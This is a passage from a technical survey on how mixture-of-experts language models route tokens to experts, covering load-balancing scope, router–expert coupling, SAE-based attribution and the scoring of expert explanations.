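An expert can also avoid interference without superposition, by using different neurons for different features. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found signs of this in six models. They tested five domains: chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the expert's routing weight, and took the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of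 these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains.

Part of that difference arises because domains use different experts. But two samples from one domain also agreed on which neurons mattered within an expert, by 22 to 40 percentage points more than if the same number of neurons had been picked at random from each expert. Many experts contained important neurons for several domains, so different neurons within an expert seem to serve different domains to some extent. The domains are broad, and narrower features within each one could still share neurons.

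If interference shapes routing, features that share an expert should occur together less often than equally common features that belong to different experts. One could test this by counting how often the SAE latents associated with an expert are active on the same token. Lasy and colleagues instead compared the latents' meanings, which provides evidence about whether an expert's features are unrelated, but not about whether interference is the cause.

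### Load balancing over a batch with few topics

A passage of text usually stays on one broad topic, so a small batch covers few topics. The load-balancing loss still pushes the router to spread the batch evenly across all experts. Lasy and colleagues point out that the router then has to send tokens from the same topic to many experts, and each expert ends up with tokens from many topics.

Suppose a corpus has equal amounts of medicine, law, programming and cookery, and a top-1 router with four experts sends each topic to its own expert with full weight. On a batch with equal amounts of all four topics, the loss (leaving out $\alpha$) is 1, the value for perfect balance. On a batch of only medicine, one expert gets every token and the loss is 4. The average loss over four single-topic batches, one per topic, is also 4, even though the experts are perfectly balanced over the four batches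 together.

The router can lower this average to 1 by splitting every topic. It could send anatomy, diseases, surgery and drugs to four different experts and split the other topics in the same way, which would give each expert a collection of unrelated subjects. But it could also divide tokens by grammatical role, sending nouns to one expert and verbs to another. Each expert would then receive tokens from every topic and still have a single describable role. Load balancing over few topics is therefore a better explanation of why topic experts might be missing than of why an expert's features should be unrelated.

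The amount of text over which developers measure balance, called the scope of the loss, matters more here than the nominal batch size. Shazeer and colleagues defined their balancing loss over a batch of inputs, but in large training runs developers split each global batch among many processors, each of which handles a micro-batch of a few sequences. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that most open-source training software measures balance within each micro-batch and then averages the losses. A micro-batch often contains text from a single domain, so this comes close to requiring balance within every sequence.

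According to Lasy and colleagues, OLMoE trained on batches of 4 million tokens, less than a millionth of its training data. Each batch still had room for almost a thousand sequences of 4,096 tokens, enough to cover many topics. The argument would therefore hardly apply to OLMoE if the loss measured balance over the whole batch, but it would apply at any global batch size if the loss measured balance on each processor separately. The batch size for gpt-oss is not public.

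Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of scope directly. Their longer runs used global batches of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, nearly the same as OLMoE's. They trained the same model with different scopes, the smallest of which was two sequences. To widen the scope, the processors only have to exchange the fraction of tokens that each expert receives. The table gives the models' perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better:

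| Total parameters | Training tokens | Narrow scope (sequences) | Perplexity | Wide scope (sequences) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 512 | 8.038 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 2 | 7.383 | 512 | 7.198 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 512 | 5.603 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 128 | 5.779 |

Measuring balance over a wider scope improved every model. A wider scope includes more tokens as well as more topics, so Qiu and colleagues also tested a version that measured balance on a random sample of the global batch, with only as many tokens as a micro-batch. In the two settings with the smallest model, this gave perplexities of 8.041 and 7.214, almost as good as with the wide scope. The variety of the text therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain. Reducing the weight of the narrow loss to an eighth helped much less,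 lowering perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.159.

Scope also affected which experts the models used. With a narrow scope, the experts' shares of tokens were similar on code, mathematics and English literature, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 15%. With a wide scope, many experts exceeded 20% on mathematics. Three kinds of Chinese text shared many frequently used experts, and these hardly overlapped with those for code. This supports an important step in Lasy and colleagues' argument, that balancing over few topics suppresses specialisation by topic.

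Qiu and colleagues measured only how often each domain used each expert, so their results do not show that narrow-scope load balancing gives experts unrelated features. They acknowledge that they did not validate specialisation more rigorously. One could test this by training SAEs on the narrow-scope and wide-scope models and comparing the features that select each expert. If load balancing is the main cause of superposed specialisation, the wide-scope model's experts should have more closely related features.

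It also matters when the scope of the loss is widened. When Qiu and colleagues widened it from 2 to 512 sequences after 10,000 of 100,000 training steps, the final perplexity was 7.283, compared with 7.199 when the scope was wide throughout. Switching after 50,000 steps gave 7.322. They take this as a sign that routers settle early in training. If so, a narrow scope at the start could have lasting effects on which features share an expert.

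Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, propose a mechanism for this loss of specialisation. Suppose that every activation vector in a batch is the sum of a shared vector $\mu$ and a token-specific part that averages to zero. When the logits are small, the softmax is nearly linear, and the average weight $\bar g_i$ of expert $i$ over the batch is approximately

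$$\bar g_i \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N}\left(w_i \cdot \mu - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \cdot \mu\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the centred logit that $\mu$ gives to expert $i$. The weights are balanced only if this logit is zero for every expert, so $\mu$ must have no effect on selection. In a batch about medicine, $\mu$ includes whatever direction marks medical text, and the loss trains the router not to respond to that direction. In a varied batch, the component along that direction varies between tokens, so it belongs mostly to the token-specific part, which the router can still use.

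Wang and colleagues proved this for a simplified loss and offer it only as a possible explanation of the results of Qiu and colleagues. It doesn't explain why a wide scope also helps models that balance through biases, since balancing sends no gradient to the router in those models. Qiu and colleagues found that a wide scope lowered perplexity in such models from 8.521 to 8.080.

The evidence for this mechanism in trained models is suggestive. Wang and colleagues found that the activations of different tokens in gpt-oss-20b become more alike in deeper layers, and that the router puts less weight on the direction they share. They didn't see the router reduce this weight in Trinity-Mini, which balances the load on its experts without a loss term. But Trinity-Mini was also trained with a different optimiser, and its activations don't become more alike with depth, so the comparison can't isolate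 the effect of the balancing loss.

### Coupling between the router and its experts

Ahrac and colleagues explain routing by the way gradients change the weights. As already noted, each token that the router sends to expert $i$ changes the expert's router row by a multiple of the token's activation $x$. The same holds for the weights that read the expert's input:

$$\Delta w_i = a\,x, \qquad \Delta u_{i,m} = b_m\,x$$

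Here $u_{i,m}$ is the vector of input weights for the expert's neuron $m$, and $a$ and $b_m$ are numbers that depend on the prediction error. The router row and the expert's input weights therefore accumulate the same activations in different proportions, which Ahrac and colleagues call geometric coupling. Modern optimisers can weaken this coupling.

If the weights are coupled, a token with a high routing logit for an expert should produce large inputs to that expert's neurons. Ahrac and colleagues tested this on the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles and found that the neurons' inputs grew with the logit in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

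Comparing selected with unselected experts gave more mixed results. Each expert in these models has two input matrices, called "gate" and "up". In OLMoE, selected experts had larger inputs from both matrices in all 16 layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B the difference was clear only for the gate matrix, and in DeepSeek-V4-Flash only for the up matrix. Trained models therefore show coupling, but less uniformly than the derivation suggests.

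Ahrac and colleagues also built a router without learned weights. It keeps a running average of the activations sent to each expert and selects the experts whose averages have the highest cosine similarity with the new token, after adding a bias to balance the load. In a model with about a billion parameters, this gave a training perplexity of 15.40, compared with 15.01 for a learned router. Sending each token to the experts whose earlier tokens it most resembles can therefore reproduce much of what the learned router does. The new router did worst on rare tokens and on tokens that fell between experts. They tried it in only one model configuration, so the difference in perplexity at larger scales is unknown.

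Coupling can explain why an assignment persists once it has begun, since each token routed to an expert makes that expert's router row more similar to the tokens it already receives. On its own, coupling favours grouping related features, provided that they have similar directions. Suppose two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. A router row halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each. If the directions are orthogonal, as those of unrelated features might be, the similarity is only 0.71. An expert can still receive both kinds of token if no other expert fits them better, so coupling allows unrelated features to share an expert but doesn't favour that outcome. These experiments don't address whether features that share an expert have similar directions.

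Ahrac and colleagues argue that the usual load-balancing loss breaks the coupling by updating every expert's row on every token. Their evidence is that the router rows were more similar in the model they trained with this loss, but that model also had a penalty on large logits, which the other model lacked. More importantly, the vector that the rows share doesn't affect selection, which is what the condition derived by Wang and colleagues requires. Selection depends on the differences between the rows, and the rows' similarity alone does not show that those differences became less informative.

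### Whether selection follows the geometry of activations

Wang and colleagues attribute specialisation to the arrangement of a model's hidden states (its activation vectors) rather than to the router. The logits of two tokens with hidden states $x$ and $x'$ differ by $W_r(x - x')$, so tokens with similar hidden states get similar logits and should select similar experts. A domain will therefore have its own experts if its hidden states lie close together and far from those of other domains.

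In five models, pairs of tokens from 16 web texts had similar logits when their activations were similar, while pairs with different activations could have either similar or different logits. Whole texts followed much the same pattern. Across 100 general web texts and 100 mathematical ones, texts with more similar average activations used more similar experts, and a general text and a mathematical text tended to have less similar activations than two texts of the same kind. This explains how experts can seem to specialise in mathematics when one compares large collections of text.

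These results are weak evidence for any view of what experts specialise in, because similar inputs give similar outputs under any linear map, including an untrained router. Wang and colleagues write that similarity of hidden states is necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but the pairs with different activations and similar logits show that it is not necessary. The geometric account allows for these pairs, which are the ones that matter for polysemantic selection, but it doesn't predict how common they are or which features they contain. It also doesn't explain why training arranges the activations as it does.

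Their cases where expert selection did not follow the subject of the text are more informative. They examined which experts were used on solutions that 60 models wrote for 30 competition math problems. Different models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly as many as one model's solutions to different problems. The way a model writes seems to affect selection about as much as the problem it is solving.

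When gpt-oss-20b read an exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon, its last layers used almost the same experts for both. The experts diverged as the model generated an answer to the question. Wang and colleagues suggest that the last layers prepare the same output whatever the prompt is about, because gpt-oss-20b begins its responses with the same few formatting tokens. Removing the formatting that marks the prompt as part of a conversation reduced the overlap, which fits this explanation.

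### Grouping tokens by the processing they need

If expert selection in late layers depends on the upcoming output, tokens with unrelated meanings could share an expert because they need the same processing. For example, after the first part of a split word, such as "haemo" or "electro", the model has to predict the rest. An expert that completes split words would receive tokens from medicine, engineering and many other subjects. Its selection would look polysemantic if judged by subject, even though the expert has a single function.

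Lasy and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it to future work. They connect it with computation in superposition, but an expert that groups tokens by function should do much the same to all of them, while one that computes in superposition should apply a different operation to each kind of token. One could distinguish the two by comparing what an expert adds to the residual stream for each of the unrelated features that select it.

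*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) defines two measures that could help: routing specialisation, based on the tokens an expert receives, and functional specialisation, based on the words its output makes more likely. Both scores run from 0, for an expert that matches the layer's average, towards 1, for one with a narrow niche. A low routing score and a high functional score would fit grouping by function. The functional score is less reliable in early layers, whose outputs don't correspond as cleanly to words.

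Zhou and colleagues compared the neurons most important for multiple-choice questions with those most important for free-form text in the same subject or language. The two sets overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with 67% between samples of multiple-choice questions and 61% between samples of free-form text. The most important neurons therefore differ by task format as well as by subject. But multiple-choice questions also contain different words, such as the letters that label the options, so content may explain part of the difference.

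In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) forced Qwen3-30B-A3B to use, after colons in program code, the experts its router usually selects for colons in clock times. The share of digits in the model's output rose from 9% to 79%. Forcing the experts for religious words made such words about seven times as likely as forcing random experts did, but hardly changed what the model wrote.

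Athmaram and colleagues found a likely reason for this difference other than experts mattering more for form than for meaning. Digits make further digits more likely, so a small push can be enough. Forcing the experts on the first token alone raised the share of digits to 21%. The intervention also gave each forced expert a weight of about 0.96, while a top-ranked expert normally has about 0.42. The religion experts do carry some meaning independent of the particular words, since they were identified from Chinese words but their effect was measured on English ones.

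## What selects an expert in trained language models

Researchers first looked for the roles of experts by counting which tokens and topics each expert received. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, ran Mixtral 8x7B, which selects 2 of 8 experts in each layer, on parts of the Pile, a collection of text sorted by source. In the first, middle and last layers, the experts' shares of tokens were very similar for scientific papers written in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems differed, and only marginally. Selection followed the form of the text more clearly than its topic. Indentation in code, for example, always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share experts. In the middle layer, 24% to 28% of consecutive tokens had the same top-ranked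 expert, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

Other models gave similar results. In the small standard model that *ReMoE* (2024) uses for comparison, most experts received roughly equal shares of tokens from six sources of text. According to *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026), early studies of multilingual models reported experts that mainly served particular languages, but later studies of general-purpose models found that routing matches human subject categories only weakly.

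Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert $E_i$ and each part $u$ they computed

$$\frac{p(u \mid E_i)}{p(u)}$$

which is the fraction of the expert's tokens that come from $u$, divided by the fraction of all tokens that come from $u$. By Bayes' rule, the same ratio gives how much more often the router selects the expert on $u$ than on the whole collection. An expert with an even share of the load runs on 12.5% of tokens (4 of 32 experts), so its ratio can't exceed 8. If each part of the Pile had its own experts, most ratios would be near 0 and a few would be near 8. In layers 4, 12 and 20, most were close to 1, although some experts strongly favoured a source such as GitHub or ArXiv.

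This is good evidence against experts that each serve one source of text. It is weaker evidence against experts for domains that are smaller or defined differently, as Lasy and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an expert for verbs would have a single role but a ratio near 1 on every part of the Pile. Finding what an expert's tokens have in common requires a more detailed description of them than their source.

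### How RouterInterp finds an expert's features

RouterInterp, the method that Lasy and colleagues propose, describes tokens by their SAE latents. They applied it to five layers of gpt-oss-20b and four layers of OLMoE. For every token and every active latent, they estimate how much the latent adds to an expert's routing margin $m_i$:

$$c_{if}(x) = z_f \; d_f \cdot \nabla_x m_i(x)$$

Here $z_f$ is the latent's strength, $d_f$ is its direction, and the gradient $\nabla_x m_i$ measures how the margin changes as $x$ changes. If $x$ is the router's direct input, the estimate is the formula given earlier for a feature's contribution to the margin. It does not account for the SAE's reconstruction error or the possibility that removing the latent changes which expert sets the threshold.

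A latent that raises an expert's margin on every token does little to explain when the router selects that expert. Lasy and colleagues therefore score each latent by a difference between two averages:

$$S_{if} = \mathbb{E}\left[c_{if}^{+} \mid E_i \text{ selected}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[c_{if}^{+} \mid E_i \text{ not selected}\right]$$

The plus sign means that negative contributions count as zero. A latent that adds 0.8 on average when the expert runs and 0.7 when it doesn't gets a score of 0.1. The averages include tokens on which the latent is inactive, so common latents have an advantage. A latent that adds 0.5 to the margin on one in a hundred of the expert's tokens counts as much as one that adds 5 on one in a thousand.

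Finally, they assign each latent to at most one expert, the one for which it has the highest attribution score, and keep the highest-scoring latents for each expert. They compare this ranking with two simpler ones by training classifiers to predict, from the chosen latents alone, whether the router selects the expert. One of the simpler rankings uses how much stronger a latent is when the expert runs, and the other uses the cosine similarity between the latent's direction and the expert's router row. The attribution score did best in all five layers of gpt-oss-20b, and cosine similarity did clearly worse when the number of latents was small. This fits the mathematics of the router, since similarity to one expert's row doesn't account for the experts that compete with it.

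### Whether an expert's features share a subject

To compare domain specialisation with superposed specialisation, Lasy and colleagues took the top 20 latents for each expert. A language model described each latent based on the texts that activated it most. A small text-embedding model then turned the descriptions into vectors, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, grouped them into about 50 clusters. Lasy and colleagues counted how many clusters each expert's 20 latents occupied.

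Their version of the domain specialisation hypothesis predicts one cluster per expert, and superposed specialisation predicts a number approaching 20. If each latent fell at random into one of 50 equally large clusters, the expected number would be

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

In the deepest layers that Lasy and colleagues tested, the average was 11.3 clusters for gpt-oss-20b (layer 20) and 10.8 for OLMoE (layer 15). Both figures are about a third of the way from chance to a single cluster. They conclude that experts have some thematic coherence but still cover many unrelated subjects, which they take as evidence for superposed specialisation.

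An example from layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b shows what such a collection looks like. Lasy and colleagues picked Expert 2 at random and list five of its latents:

- injury words, such as "bruised", and fragments such as "abras" and "haemat"
- code and scientific notation
- punctuation in code, citations and mathematical expressions
- the last parts of brand names, company names and technical terms
- electronic components, such as "diode", "resistor" and "rectifier"

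RouterInterp's description of the whole expert merges the second and third into one context, technical and structured writing, and keeps the other three separate. Injuries and electronic components are unrelated. Other experts combine C and C++ preprocessor directives with spices and herbs, or medical conditions with electronic components.

Expert 2's latents differ in subject but may share a function. "Abras" and "haemat" are pieces of longer words, and the example texts for electronic components include "rectifiers" split after "rect". The brand-name latent also responds to parts of names. An expert that helps the model handle split and rare words would receive all of these, much like the word-completing expert imagined earlier. Punctuation in code doesn't fit this account, and neither does "diode" as a whole word. So Expert 2 looks polysemantic by subject and perhaps somewhat less so by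 function.

The average of about 11 clusters per expert is harder to interpret than the examples, because one cluster per expert is too strict a standard for domain specialisation. Each latent belongs to at most one expert, so 20 latents for each of 32 experts make 640 different latents. If these were split equally among 50 clusters, each cluster would contain about 13, too few to include all 20 of an expert's latents. Clusters may also be narrower than domains, so the latents of an expert for medicine alone could fall into several clusters.

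The figure for chance is uncertain too, because k-means clusters are rarely the same size. If ten of the 50 clusters contained 80% of the latents, random assignment would spread an expert's latents over only about 11.9 clusters on average. That is close to the observed 11.3, so the apparent coherence would nearly disappear. Lasy and colleagues do not report a baseline from shuffling the actual latents among the experts, which would give the correct figure for chance. They also do not report how similar an expert's clusters are to one another, which would show whether the clusters belong to one domain.

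Assigning each latent to one expert can also distort the count, making an expert look more mixed or more specialised than it is. The router of gpt-oss-20b selects four experts per token, so several experts may respond to the same latents. Suppose expert A scores highly on 20 medical latents, but expert B scores slightly higher on ten of them. Expert A loses those ten, and ten weaker latents from other subjects may take their place, making a medical expert look mixed. An expert that responds to both medicine and law, on the other hand, would look purely medical if other experts scored higher on all the legal latents. Lasy and colleagues use the rule to isolate what distinguishes experts from one another, which is a reasonable aim, but the resulting list doesn't include everything that selects an expert.

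The SAEs also leave out what attention adds before the router. Attention might add the same feature, such as one that marks technical terms in a list, to tokens about bruises and tokens about diodes. If that feature caused the selection, the expert would have one trigger, but an SAE trained on activations from before attention would show only the unrelated features that tend to accompany it. Training SAEs on the router's direct input would remove this ambiguity.

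The clusters therefore support only the conclusion that the latents that best distinguish an expert usually have descriptions on several subjects, sometimes plainly unrelated ones. How much of an expert's selection depends on unrelated subjects remains uncertain.

### Predicting selection from features

Lasy and colleagues also measured how well SAE latents predict which experts run. For each expert they trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on the latents of about a million tokens. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted selections that are correct) and recall (the share of actual selections that it predicts), and then averaged over experts to get the macro-F1. A classifier that predicts selection on every token has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of positive cases, $p$, so its score is

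$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

With an even load, each expert in gpt-oss-20b runs on 12.5% of tokens, and always predicting selection scores 0.22.

The table compares classifiers that use up to 128 latents per token with two kinds of baseline. The token baselines predict the experts that ran most often on the same token, or on the same token when the preceding token also matched. The other baseline, in the last column, uses the 128 largest coordinates of the residual stream, which Lasy and colleagues call neurons.

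| Layer of gpt-oss-20b | Single token | Token pair | 1 latent | 8 latents | 32 latents | 128 latents | 128 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.183 | 0.235 | 0.490 | 0.569 | 0.519 |
| 8 | 0.442 | 0.511 | 0.260 | 0.380 | 0.640 | 0.702 | 0.638 |
| 12 | 0.296 | 0.356 | 0.185 | 0.267 | 0.632 | 0.730 | 0.586 |
| 16 | 0.343 | 0.406 | 0.089 | 0.249 | 0.414 | 0.439 | 0.559 |
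| 20 | 0.369 | 0.411 | 0.280 | 0.617 | 0.749 | 0.789 | 0.630 |

In layer 12, the token alone predicts whether an expert is selected only a little better than always predicting that it is, so most of the choice must depend on context. This helps explain why token counts revealed so little about experts. In layer 4, pairs of tokens predict selection almost as well as 128 latents. Selection in the smaller OLMoE model is more predictable from tokens. In its layer 11, single tokens score 0.564, 32 neurons score 0.666 and 32 latents score 0.740.

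The latents' advantage over neurons shows that they compactly summarise what matters for routing, but not that the router responds to them as separate units. The comparison allows both kinds of classifier the same number of active inputs per token, but each SAE classifier can learn a weight for each of 131,072 latents, while each neuron classifier has only 2,880 weights. The near-perfect reconstruction from the router's own directions by Labzin and colleagues shows that a classifier without a limit on active inputs would not need an SAE.

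Predictions of expert selection improve as the number of latents kept per token rises from 1 to 128, which Lasy and colleagues regard as consistent with polysemantic experts. However, this number measures how many features of the same token help to determine the choice, and with a linear router we would expect many to contribute whatever the expert's role. Polysemantic selection requires many latents across the whole collection of texts, but not necessarily on any one token. For example, if "bruise" alone selected an expert in some texts and "diode" alone selected it in others, one latent per token could be enough to predict selection, provided it was the right one.

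Predicting an expert's selection may instead take several latents because the expert responds to a conjunction of features. Suppose its margin is positive only when features for French and for law are both strong. Predicting its selection then takes two latents, whose descriptions would probably fall into different clusters, even though the expert has a single subject, French law. The latents may also be redundant. When Lasy and colleagues gave the classifiers a fixed set of latents for each expert, the score rose only gradually beyond about 50 latents. They infer that many latents carry overlapping information about routing.

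Neither conjunction nor redundancy can easily explain why injury words and electronic components share an expert, because the two rarely occur together and carry different information. But we can't infer from a few striking pairs how many of an average expert's 11 clusters are independent triggers. One could test this by taking texts in which only one of the expert's latents is active, removing that latent while the model runs, and checking whether the router still selects the expert. Lasy and colleagues only estimated the effects of removal, using gradients.

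In layer 16, the latents score 0.439 and the neurons 0.559, the only case in which neurons do better. The latents' score falls to 0.297 with the sparser SAE, which has 64 active latents. Lasy and colleagues attribute this to poor reconstruction, since the SAEs for this layer leave 19% to 23% of the variance unexplained, more than in any other layer they tested. Reconstruction can't fully explain how the layers differ, though, because the SAEs for layer 4 have the best reconstruction, leaving only 4% to 5% unexplained, yet that layer has the second-lowest score with 128 latents. Attention's contribution before the router acts may matter more in some layers than in others.

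### Scoring explanations of experts

The last stage of RouterInterp turns an expert's latents into a description in words. For each of 45 latents per expert, the language model Claude Sonnet 5 receives passages in which the latent is active, some where the expert runs and some where it doesn't. It then writes one description of when the router selects the expert, merging similar patterns and keeping different ones separate.

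To test a description, Lasy and colleagues gave it to another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with 100 new passages. The router had selected the expert for at least one token in 15 of them and for none in the other 85. The model had to judge whether any highlighted token matched the description in its context. In the positive passages the highlighted tokens were those that the expert had processed, and in the negative ones they were random. The explanation score is the F1 of these judgements, averaged over experts and layers:

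| Basis of the explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |
| Passages with the highest router scores | 0.417 | not reported |
| Frequent token pairs, summarised by a language model | 0.417 | not reported |
| Passages with the expert's largest outputs | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Always answering yes | 0.261 | 0.261 |

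On gpt-oss-20b, RouterInterp improves on the token list by about 65%. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Lasy and colleagues reported a 77% improvement over earlier methods.

A score of 0.49 still means many errors. For the version with 64 active latents, Lasy and colleagues report a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64, which corresponds to finding about 10 of the 15 positive passages and wrongly accepting about 11 of the 85 negative ones. Descriptions based on passages with high router scores found about 12 of the 15 but wrongly accepted about 28 negative ones. Lasy and colleagues think these descriptions are too general because no single kind of example can represent all of an expert's subjects.

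The length of the descriptions is some evidence for this view, since an expert with one easily stated subject shouldn't need such a long description. With more latents, descriptions became longer and scored higher, but the gains diminished. Going from 25 to 45 latents added about 90 tokens and only about 0.03 to the score. The later latents may also add detail about the same subjects, so we can't infer from the higher scores how many separate subjects an expert has.

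The scores are also an imperfect measure of how well the latents explain routing. In layer 16, where the latents predict selection worst, RouterInterp reached 0.516, its second-highest score among the five layers with the same SAEs. Lasy and colleagues suggest that using language models to write and judge the descriptions can hide the effects of a poor SAE. The judging itself seems reasonable, since on 150 examples from layer 12, people agreed with the model 86% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

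Using passages where the expert never runs as negatives probably makes the task easier than predicting selection on ordinary text. If tokens were independent, an expert that runs on one token in eight would be absent from only 1.4% of 32-token passages. Neighbouring tokens tend to share experts, so the real figure is higher, but these passages still differ from typical text in ways that a description of a topic or format could capture.

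### Labels based on what an expert contributes

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee reach a more favourable conclusion about individual experts, arguing that they are fine-grained specialists in linguistic or semantic tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Earlier work had disagreed about whether experts specialise in broad domains, which is how Herbst et al. classify the findings of *OLMoE* (2024), or in tokens and syntax, as in Mixtral.

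Their method is the source of the row on largest outputs in the table above. They took about 62,500 random sequences of 32 tokens from the Pile and ranked them for each expert by

$$\max_{x} \; g_i(x)\, \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$$

which is the size of the largest vector that the expert added to the residual stream in the sequence. They kept the top 40. The language model Gemini 3 Flash saw 20 of these, along with the words that the expert's output made most likely, and wrote a label of one sentence. The same model then had to apply the label to 20 test sequences, ten from the remaining top examples and ten from other experts in the same layer.

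The labels covered all experts in eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. In layer 15 of OLMoE, the label for Expert 17, which predicts closing braces in LaTeX, scored 1.0. In layer 14, the label for an expert on the rules of role-playing games scored 0.82.

These scores aren't comparable with those of Lasy and colleagues because F1 depends on the share of positive examples. Always answering yes gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the examples are positive, but 0.26 when 15% are. A label that fits 80% of positive examples and 20% of negative ones scores 0.80 in the balanced test, but only 0.55 with 15 positive and 85 negative examples.

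But balance can't account for the whole difference. When Lasy and colleagues applied Herbst and colleagues' method to OLMoE under their own conditions, the average score was 0.305, and 19% of the experts had descriptions so narrow that they scored zero. Their scorer was stricter, since it required a match with a specific pattern in context. More importantly, they tested descriptions on passages in which the router had selected the expert, whether or not the expert contributed much, while Herbst and colleagues tested descriptions on the same kind of extreme examples they had used to write them.

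An OLMoE expert with an even share of the load runs on about 250,000 of the two million tokens in Herbst and colleagues' sample, but the model wrote its label from only 20 sequences. If the expert responds to several unrelated subjects but produces its largest outputs on one of them, those sequences will mostly show that subject. Herbst and colleagues choose examples by output because an expert may run on a token and contribute almost nothing. This makes sense for describing what an expert contributes, but it leaves most of the expert's selections unexplained. They also don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

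Even among the top examples, some labels combine unrelated things. In ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, one expert's label covers algebraic variables and Japanese honorific prefixes, and another's covers number sequences and phrases about schools. Other labels are too general to identify an expert. In the first labelled layer of OLMoE, several experts have nearly the same label, which describes parts of words within proper nouns and technical terms.

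Several of the failures suggest roles that don't depend on subject. Herbst and colleagues found that one OLMoE expert responds to whatever follows beginnings such as "up", "off" and "we", as in "upholstered", "Wehrmacht" and "WeWork". Its label described suffixes in names and technical terms instead, and scored 0.38. Another expert completes file paths, web addresses, abbreviations such as "i.e." and words such as "jungle". Its label mentioned only abbreviations, so it matched no wrong examples but just 30% of the right ones. Clustering by subject would make these experts' tokens look like arbitrary collections.

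The measures of routing and functional specialisation introduced earlier give some support to such roles. When Herbst and colleagues divided the vocabulary into 5,000 clusters, the LaTeX expert had a routing score of 0.065 and a functional score of 0.349. The tokens it received were close to the layer's average, while the words it promoted were much more distinctive. The role-playing expert showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.102 and 0.417. However, the routing score ignores context, so it can be low even when an expert's inputs are related. The role-playing expert receives many common words such as "and" and "into", but in its top examples they come from texts about games. A third expert, which handles parts of Asian and African names, had a higher routing score (0.176) than functional score (0.130).

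Herbst and colleagues also generated new texts from the labels of 30 OLMoE experts and measured how much each expert contributed to the expected next word. In most cases, the expert whose label was used was among the eight largest contributors. This is good evidence that the labels describe something the experts do, but it doesn't rule out that they do other things too. On texts written for other experts' labels, the router left the expert unselected 80% of the time. This adds little evidence that the experts are selective, because OLMoE selects only 8 of 64 experts and a random expert would go unselected 87.5% of the time.

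Studies that tie experts to a language or a task have the same limit, as Lasy and colleagues point out, because an expert used for one task may also be used for others. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) finds that experts favour particular linguistic categories but also process others. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) calls an expert language-exclusive if one language dominates its routing frequencies, but such an expert could still process many unrelated subjects in that language. A high routing frequency within a language also doesn't mean that most of the expert's tokens are in that language. If an expert runs on 60% of Spanish tokens and 12.5% of all tokens, and Spanish makes up 1% of the text, then fewer than 5% of the tokens it processes are Spanish.

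## Whether features are encoded by experts selected together

When an expert runs for both injuries and electronic components, its selection alone doesn't show which is present, but the other experts selected for the same token might. In such a combination code, several experts together would mark one feature. RouterInterp, the method of Lasy and colleagues, instead explains each expert by a combination of features.

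### The inputs that select a set

Under top-1 routing without biases, expert $i$ runs when its logit is higher than every other expert's:

$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot x > 0 \quad \text{for every } j \neq i$$

If two inputs satisfy these inequalities, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. The inputs that select a given expert therefore form a convex cone. In the three-expert example, "bruise" and "diode" each select expert 1, so any mixture of the two also selects it.

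Chaudhari and colleagues point out that this no longer holds when the router selects more than one expert, because each expert's region is a union of cones, which is generally not convex. Suppose a router selects two of three experts. Logits of (1, 0, 3) select experts 1 and 3, and logits of (1, 3, 0) select experts 1 and 2. Adding the two inputs gives logits of (2, 3, 3), which select experts 2 and 3, so expert 1 runs for each input but not for their sum.

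The inputs that select one exact set do form a single cone. The router selects the set $\mathcal{T}$ when every member has a higher logit than every non-member:

$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot x > 0 \quad \text{for every } i \in \mathcal{T} \text{ and } j \notin \mathcal{T}$$

Selecting 4 of 32 experts gives 4 × 28 = 112 inequalities. They have the same form as before, so the same argument applies. One expert's region is the union of the cones of all 4,495 sets that contain it.

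Under top-k routing, the inputs that select a given set of experts thus form a convex cone, as the inputs that select a single expert do under top-1. A cone need not have a single meaning, though; expert 1's cone in the three-expert example contains both "bruise" and "diode". Router biases such as those in gpt-oss-20b add a constant to each inequality, so the region is still convex in the space of normalised inputs but is no longer a cone.

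### How much a set could encode

The number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of experts. Its base-2 logarithm is the largest number of bits that one layer's selection can carry:

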